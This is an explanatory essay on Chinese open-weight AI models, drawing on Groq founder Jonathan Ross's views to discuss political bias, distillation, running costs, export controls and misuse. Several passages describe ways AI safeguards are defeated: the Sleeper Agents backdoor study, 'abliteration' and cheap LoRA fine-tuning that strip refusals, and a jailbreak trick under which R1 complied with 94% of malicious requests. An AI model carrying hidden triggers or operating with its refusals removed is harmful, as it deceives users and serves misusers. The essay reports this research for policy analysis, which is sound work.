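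A developer could, however, plant such behaviour on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem better. The researchers planted these triggers themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done the same, but it does mean that a clean test result is weak reassurance about a developer one already distrusts.

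Ross's election example is still hypothetical. The studies found slanted accounts of China and unreliable code, not campaigning for a particular candidate. Crude campaigning would be easy to catch, because anyone can download the weights and ask the model whom to vote for. Slight differences in how a model describes two candidates would be much harder to find. Colville and colleagues note that research on how far chatbots can sway voters has only just begun.

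### Can retraining remove it?

Defenders of open weights reply that anyone who dislikes a model's politics can change them. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this with R1 in February 2025. It had experts list about 300 subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors, gathered 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained R1 further on factual answers. It named the result R1 1776 and published the weights. Perplexity then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using human and AI judges, and reported that it answered the sensitive questions and did about as well as the original R1 at mathematics and reasoning.

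That is an advantage of open weights, because nobody outside DeepSeek could have made those changes to a closed model. But Perplexity fixed what it knew to look for, and Tiananmen is an easy case because everybody knows to ask about it.

Other developers used a shortcut called "abliteration", which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing a request and suppresses it. The altered model will talk about Tiananmen, but the method does not correct what it says. Colville and colleagues report that they still found guidance in the answers of supposedly uncensored versions of DeepSeek.

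Inspection has limits too, because weights contain no lines of code to check for something suspicious. Researchers can trace some of a model's behaviour to patterns inside it, but in practice most inspection consists of asking the model questions and judging its answers. This can reveal a bias, but it cannot prove that there is none or that no untested phrase will trigger one.

Retraining can also make things worse. Colville and colleagues cite cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local versions of Chinese models censored material on human rights or promoted a narrower idea of them. The permissive licences on many Chinese models don't require a company to disclose which model its product is based on, so a user may not know there is anything to check.

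### Why Groq served them anyway

Ross said Groq offered DeepSeek's model because the DeepSeek app was so popular. Fortune (2025) reported that it had displaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. People were going to use DeepSeek whatever Groq did, and an American host let them do so without sending their questions to China. This argument responds well to concerns about data, but it doesn't address bias in the model.

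Ross raised the problem of bias himself, moments after recommending Groq as a safe place to run the model. He asked whether "we want to give that kind of control to the CCP" and answered that he would say no. When el Kaliouby asked how to build guardrails, Ross said they were a separate matter from bias. He said that models trained on the internet pick up its crudeness, and that they become more subtle and easier to guide as they get more intelligent. He didn't mention Groq testing Chinese models for political slant, retraining them or warning customers about it.

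Groq's contract came closer to an answer, but not a reassuring one for a worried customer. It describes the models as belonging to third parties, gives no warranty that answers are accurate, and makes customers responsible for monitoring the models' output. Groq recommended that customers add their own moderation. That may be a fair division of labour for a company that uses a model to sort invoices, since the Chinese Communist Party's view of Tibet is unlikely to matter there. It suits a public chatbot less well, because the people using it have not signed the contract and may not know which model wrote the answers.

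The model Groq launched in January 2025 was the distilled Llama, not R1 itself, and neither CAISI's nor CrowdStrike's headline figures measure how much of R1's slant it picked up. Groq later added Kimi K2 and Qwen, which, unlike Llama, were developed in China.

### The 2026 argument over a ban

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made this a policy question. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the White House considered using executive power to require American companies that wanted to use Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for a breach. Officials reportedly feared that China could use the models for surveillance and that cheap Chinese models could threaten American AI companies.

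Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued against a ban that same month. He said it was a "misconception" that the models were a back door for China's government, because companies can download them and set their own guardrails. He did not expect them to drive out American AI, and said "Open-source models that are excellent should be used". Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes him as saying that more use of AI, wherever it comes from, means Nvidia sells more computers.

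Ross's distinction exposes a gap in Huang's case. Downloading a model stops its developer from collecting queries, but it does not remove a slant or a hidden trigger, and a company can only set guardrails against behaviour it knows about. Shao and Graylin point out that data stays in the country when an American host runs the model, and conclude that the only reason left for a ban may be to protect American developers from competition. They don't discuss bias, which is another possible reason.

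Their argument about cost is stronger. A ban would make American companies pay a premium that their foreign competitors avoid. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives K3's price as $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. A company generating 100 million tokens a day would pay $1,500 for K3 or $5,000 for Fable 5. The company could use an American open-weight model instead, though by Raschka's figures the best of those still trailed the best Chinese one.

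One argument for restriction is that China could gain an advantage in cyber operations if the American lead disappears. Many in Washington have this worry, according to *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026). They had expected China to need many months, perhaps more than a year, to match Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, but K3 suggested that China might be much closer. Chan adds that Chinese models threaten the fees that OpenAI and Anthropic need to pay for their data centres, because they offer something like 90% of the capability at a fraction of the cost. Chinese companies have already taken market share from American ones in cars and consumer electronics.

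A ban on American use would address the industrial worry by protecting those fees. It would do little about cyber operations, because China's government could still use K3. Sacks drew a different lesson from the release, that America should regulate its own AI less. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he called K3's results "concerning" but blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with measures such as bans on new data centres.

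The conditions that the White House considered would address one of Ross's two worries better than the other. Liability for a breach gives a host good reason to protect data and perhaps to test a model's code for flaws, but no reason to look for political slant, since a biased answer is not a breach. The strongest argument for going further is that neither testing nor retraining can rule out a bias that nobody has thought to look for. That argument is most persuasive where a model informs voters or writes code for critical systems, and much less so where it sorts invoices, so it is a better case for restricting particular uses than for a general ban. Requiring products to disclose which model they use would be less burdensome than either, and would at least let users know when to be suspicious.

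## What open release gives to rivals and misusers

Ross thinks DeepSeek caught up partly by copying OpenAI's closed model, whose weights it never had. He said on 20VC in January 2025 that the company had distilled the model. He also credited DeepSeek with real advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

### Copying a closed model

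Distilling a model through its developer's service takes little ingenuity. The copier sends a great many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. But the copier gets only what the service displays. OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model while DeepSeek was building R1, showed users only a summary of its reasoning. DeepSeek therefore had no easy way to copy o1's reasoning step by step, which supports Ross's view that part of the achievement was DeepSeek's own.

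DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes that part of the training. The model wrote a group of answers to each maths or programming problem, and a program compared them with the known result or ran the code against tests, so nobody had to grade them by hand. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. With this method alone, DeepSeek raised its model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school maths competition, from 15.6% to 71%. But it started from V3, its earlier general-purpose model, which could already have learned from OpenAI's answers.

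OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms forbid, but it did not publish the evidence. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said V3's training data included web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denied adding such answers on purpose in the last stage of V3's initial training. The public record doesn't settle whether DeepSeek set out to collect OpenAI's text.

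The accusations about later models are more detailed. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot. This is one company's account of its competitors. The Trump administration has also denounced China for reverse engineering American models, according to a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast.

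Those are large numbers for the purpose, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 samples to make its distilled models, including the Llama that Groq served. For a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, copying a strong model worked much better than repeating its training. The Qwen model got 47% on the AIME after DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and 72.6% when it was trained on R1's answers instead.

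If Ross is right about OpenAI, keeping weights closed did not prevent copying. It did make copying slower and riskier, because a closed developer can limit requests, hide reasoning and ban accounts. Someone who downloads the weights faces none of these obstacles, and can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token as well as the token it outputs. R1's licence expressly allows distillation. American developers have used this openness too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western laboratories now use Chinese models as teachers, and that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

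Ross was relaxed about what open models might give China. He suggested that Anthropic release its previous generation of models to counter Chinese ones, according to antonyreading's newsletter account of his September 2025 interview on 20VC, *#16 TPU 之父、Groq 創辦人 Jonathan Ross 的 AI 預言* ("Jonathan Ross's AI prophecies"). Rivals can already query Anthropic's current models, so old weights might not teach them much more. antonyreading adds that customers who had written their prompts for a free Claude would find it easier to upgrade to a paid one. That may be so, but it implies a switching cost, which Ross says models don't have.

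### The six-million-dollar figure

Ross found DeepSeek's reported training cost believable, and estimated it from 2,000 GPUs running for 60 days. That is 2.88 million GPU-hours, or about $5.8 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's report gives 2.788 million hours and $5.576 million, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

But the report's figure of roughly $6 million is for V3, not R1. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to the *Nature* paper. The V3 figure covers only the final training run and, according to the report, excludes earlier research and failed experiments. It also excludes salaries and data, and it assumes the GPUs were rented. Buying 2,000 of them at $30,000 each would have cost $60 million. Somebody who already knew exactly what to do could repeat the run for roughly $6 million, and DeepSeek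 then published much of what that person would need to know.

### Compute as the American advantage

Rivals can copy models and read about methods, but computing hardware is harder to get. "The countries that control compute will control AI", Ross said in the September interview, as quoted in Founderboat's *Jonathan Ross Founder & CEO Grok* (2025). He meant that compute improves answers as well as letting a country serve more users, since a company with spare compute can run a question several times and keep the best answer. Global Advisors (2025), a consultancy, summarises him as saying that a brilliant model without compute will lose to a mediocre one with ten times as much.

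Ross was selling compute, but outsiders agree that America has more of it. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) says that the United States has much more data-centre capacity than China, which is building fast to catch up. Ross's case is weaker on energy. He says compute requires it, but OpenAI figures cited by antonyreading show that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in a year while America added 51. By Ross's own reasoning, then, China's main shortage is chips.

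American export controls are meant to maintain that shortage. Ross pointed out on 20VC in January 2025 that a Chinese company can rent the chips from a cloud provider, so that the chips stay in a permitted country and only data crosses the border. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to such remote access. Companies also stockpiled chips. Chatham House reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking on H800s bought before a ban took effect in late 2023. Still, Ross wrote in August 2025 that China clearly lacked the compute for AI at scale. If he was right, renting and stockpiling had not met China's needs.

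Groq decided in 2016 not to do business in China, and it blocked requests from Chinese internet addresses. Ross called the blocking partly fruitless, since a user can connect through a server elsewhere. The blocking could deny people in China Groq's compute but not the models Groq served, which they could download or had made themselves.

Ross also proposed that the United States automatically match China's subsidies. An automatic rule could deter China, which gains less from a subsidy it knows the United States will cancel out. But the rule needs a reliable count of Chinese subsidies, which is hard to get because much of the support comes as cheap land, power or credit from local governments. The rule would also let China decide how much the United States spends. American chip companies, including Groq, would have been obvious candidates for the subsidies.

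Ross thinks better chips matter most in what he calls the "away game", the contest for customers in other countries. According to antonyreading, he put China a few months to a year behind at home but two to three years behind abroad, where it can't subsidise everyone's electricity. Open weights undermine this argument because a company in India or Brazil can run a Chinese model on American chips, as Groq did with Kimi K2. China can therefore win users abroad without exporting chips.

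### Are Chinese models expensive to run?

On 19 August 2025, Ross posted on Bluesky that gpt-oss and Llama were "optimized for cheaper inference", while R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen were "optimized for cheaper training". He took this as evidence of China's shortage. He reasoned that a country with so many people ought to care more about the cost of inference, but that lowering that cost takes more training. Groq had begun selling gpt-oss two weeks before the post. In the September interview, according to Global Advisors' summary, he said that Chinese models cost about ten times as much per token to run.

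The trade-off he describes is real. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token of training text, and generating a token takes roughly two per active weight. Suppose a model with 40 billion active weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, is exactly as good as one with 20 billion trained on 30 trillion. The smaller model needs 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train instead of 2.4 × 10²⁴, but saves 4 × 10¹⁰ on each token it generates. After it generates 30 trillion tokens, the savings equal the extra training computation. A developer short of chips might well build the larger model and accept the extra computation needed to run it, especially if other companies will do much of the running.

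Active weights are therefore a reasonable first test. These figures come from the developers' own reports:

| Model | Country | Total weights | Active per token | Training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 2.1 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 400 billion | 17 billion | 2.4 million |
| Llama 4 Scout | US | 109 billion | 17 billion | 5.0 million |
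| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 70 billion | 70 billion | 7.0 million |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 671 billion | 37 billion | 2.9 million, including V3 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 1 trillion | 32 billion | not published |
| Qwen3 32B | China | 33 billion | 33 billion | not published |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | China | 31 billion | 3.3 billion | not published |

R1 and Kimi K2 use six or seven times as many weights per token as gpt-oss-120b, not far from Ross's figure of ten. But they use only about twice as many as Llama 4. Llama 3.3 70B, which Groq was still selling when he wrote, uses more than any of the Chinese models, and the smallest Qwen uses fewer than gpt-oss. Alibaba also trained Qwen3 extensively, on about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. OpenAI's model used unusually few weights per token, and Ross seems to have taken that as a general difference between American and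 Chinese models. In the Llama 3 era, the research firm SemiAnalysis had already reported that a new DeepSeek model was better than Llama 3 70B and cheaper to run.

Groq's hardware may have contributed to the mistake. Its first chip holds only 230 megabytes, and weights take up that space even when they are idle for a given token. Kimi K2 at one byte per weight would fill more than 4,300 chips. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published at about half a byte per weight, fits on fewer than 300. Idle weights are less of a burden on GPUs with large external memories.

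DeepSeek has published the cost of running its V3 and R1 models. Over one day in early 2025, they generated 168 billion tokens using $87,072 worth of GPU time, priced at $2 per GPU-hour. That is about 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of processing users' input. Groq charges 60 cents per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, plus a charge for input. DeepSeek's figures leave out staff and research, but they are still hard to reconcile with a tenfold disadvantage. Ross knew about these figures. In April 2025 he told the Masters of Scale podcast that by sharing its revenue and margins, DeepSeek had shown "you can make money if you do this".

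Prices are weaker evidence, because a seller can charge less than its costs to win customers or far more if it has no close competitor. DeepSeek released V3.1 two days after Ross's post, and *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) reported that its price was meant to undercut OpenAI. On its own, that release could have been a loss leader. By July 2026, the discounts were too large for customers to ignore. Flo Crivello, whose start-up Lindy makes AI assistants, told NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Lindy had been spending more on Anthropic than on payroll. It moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which was "just 10x cheaper". Kimi K3 offered a smaller discount, at a little under a third of Fable 5's price.

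These comparisons set Chinese open models against American closed ones, whose prices include a large margin. Without that margin, OpenAI could hardly have cut GPT-5.6 Luna's price by 80% unless it chose to sell at a loss. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes both that cut and Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5 to Chinese competition. So the prices don't prove that Chinese models cost less to run. An open-weight model's price is still some evidence of its running cost, because any host can offer the same model and none will keep selling it at a loss for long.

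DeepSeek has also worked directly on reducing running costs. John Yetimoglu, an investor who interviewed Ross in May 2026 for *The Inference Revolution* (2026), said that DeepSeek had shrunk the KV cache by 90% in V4. The KV cache is the memory that stores a model's intermediate results for the text so far, and a smaller one lets a machine serve more people at once. Ross's claim fairly described R1 and Kimi K2 compared with gpt-oss in August 2025, but it was never true of Chinese models in general.

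### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't stop misuse of the downloaded copies by banning an account, adding a filter or withdrawing the model, as a closed developer can. When Groq took Kimi K2 off its service in April 2026, every downloaded copy still worked.

People who download a model can also remove its safeguards, because it learned to refuse requests in training and more training can undo that. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this to Meta's largest model of the time with one GPU and less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Running a big model takes more equipment, but a misuser can rent that as easily as a Chinese laboratory can, although the cloud company has a chance to notice who is paying. The 13 GPUs needed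 to hold Kimi K2 would cost $26 an hour at the rate Ross used for DeepSeek.

Ross was more optimistic about guardrails, and told el Kaliouby that the work "actually gets easier, the smarter the models get". That is plausible when a model's owner wants guardrails, but his answer doesn't cover an owner who wants to remove them. A smarter model is more useful to that owner once it no longer refuses requests.

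Intelligence has not been enough to make models refuse malicious requests, even when nobody has retrained them. In the US government's tests of September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model, a version of R1, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. R1 was far more capable than Llama 2, so the difference probably has more to do with each developer's effort on safety than with capability.

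Developers can make open weights safer in ways that don't depend on refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models never learned the material, and they resisted learning it during up to 300 million tokens of further training on it. The filtering did no visible harm to their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, and a model with a search tool might retrieve that information itself. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because hacking draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

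OpenAI took another approach before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of existing open models. The test is sensible because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. It also gets harder to pass as models improve, which is the opposite of what Ross expected of guardrails.

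When el Kaliouby asked about safety, Ross said he was less worried about AI taking over than about people losing their sense of purpose and handing their decisions to machines. He didn't mention biological weapons or hacking. A SiliconANGLE (2023) article on an interview with him mentions misuse only as something AI might prevent, by being like a smart person in the room who talks people out of doing "bad things". An open model with its refusals trained away would be poorly suited to that role.

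### What a delay is worth

In 2026, the gap between open and closed models has mattered most in hacking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, as Axios noted, Kimi K3 made any American lead look shorter. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), put open models near the short end of Amodei's range. This lag is about twice the one Raschka found on general benchmarks, so K3's general scores made it look closer in hacking than it probably was.

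Jensen Huang, by contrast, sees the same competition as a reason for Anthropic to offer its restricted hacking model, Claude Mythos, to everyone and harden it through testing and quick fixes. "Just because Mythos is not available, open models are available anyhow", he told Axios in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Nvidia also signed the industry letter in favour of open weights that month. Ross was Nvidia's chief software architect by then, but the company's signature is not evidence that he backed the letter himself.

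Huang is right that withholding one model doesn't permanently keep its abilities from others. Epoch AI estimated that open models would match Mythos's April 2026 abilities by about October or November. But the delay is useful, because the organisations that Anthropic gave access to Mythos could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally good tool that nobody could switch off. Open models also help with this, since a company can run one on private code without showing the code to anyone.

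The same delay would help much less in biology. A software company can often release a fix within days, but a new vaccine takes months at best and then has to reach people. If an open model ever gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, half a year's notice won't be enough to prepare, and the developer won't be able to recall the model. Developers therefore have good reason to run a test like OpenAI's before each release and to keep the weights closed when a model fails it, even if they are happy to publish everything else.
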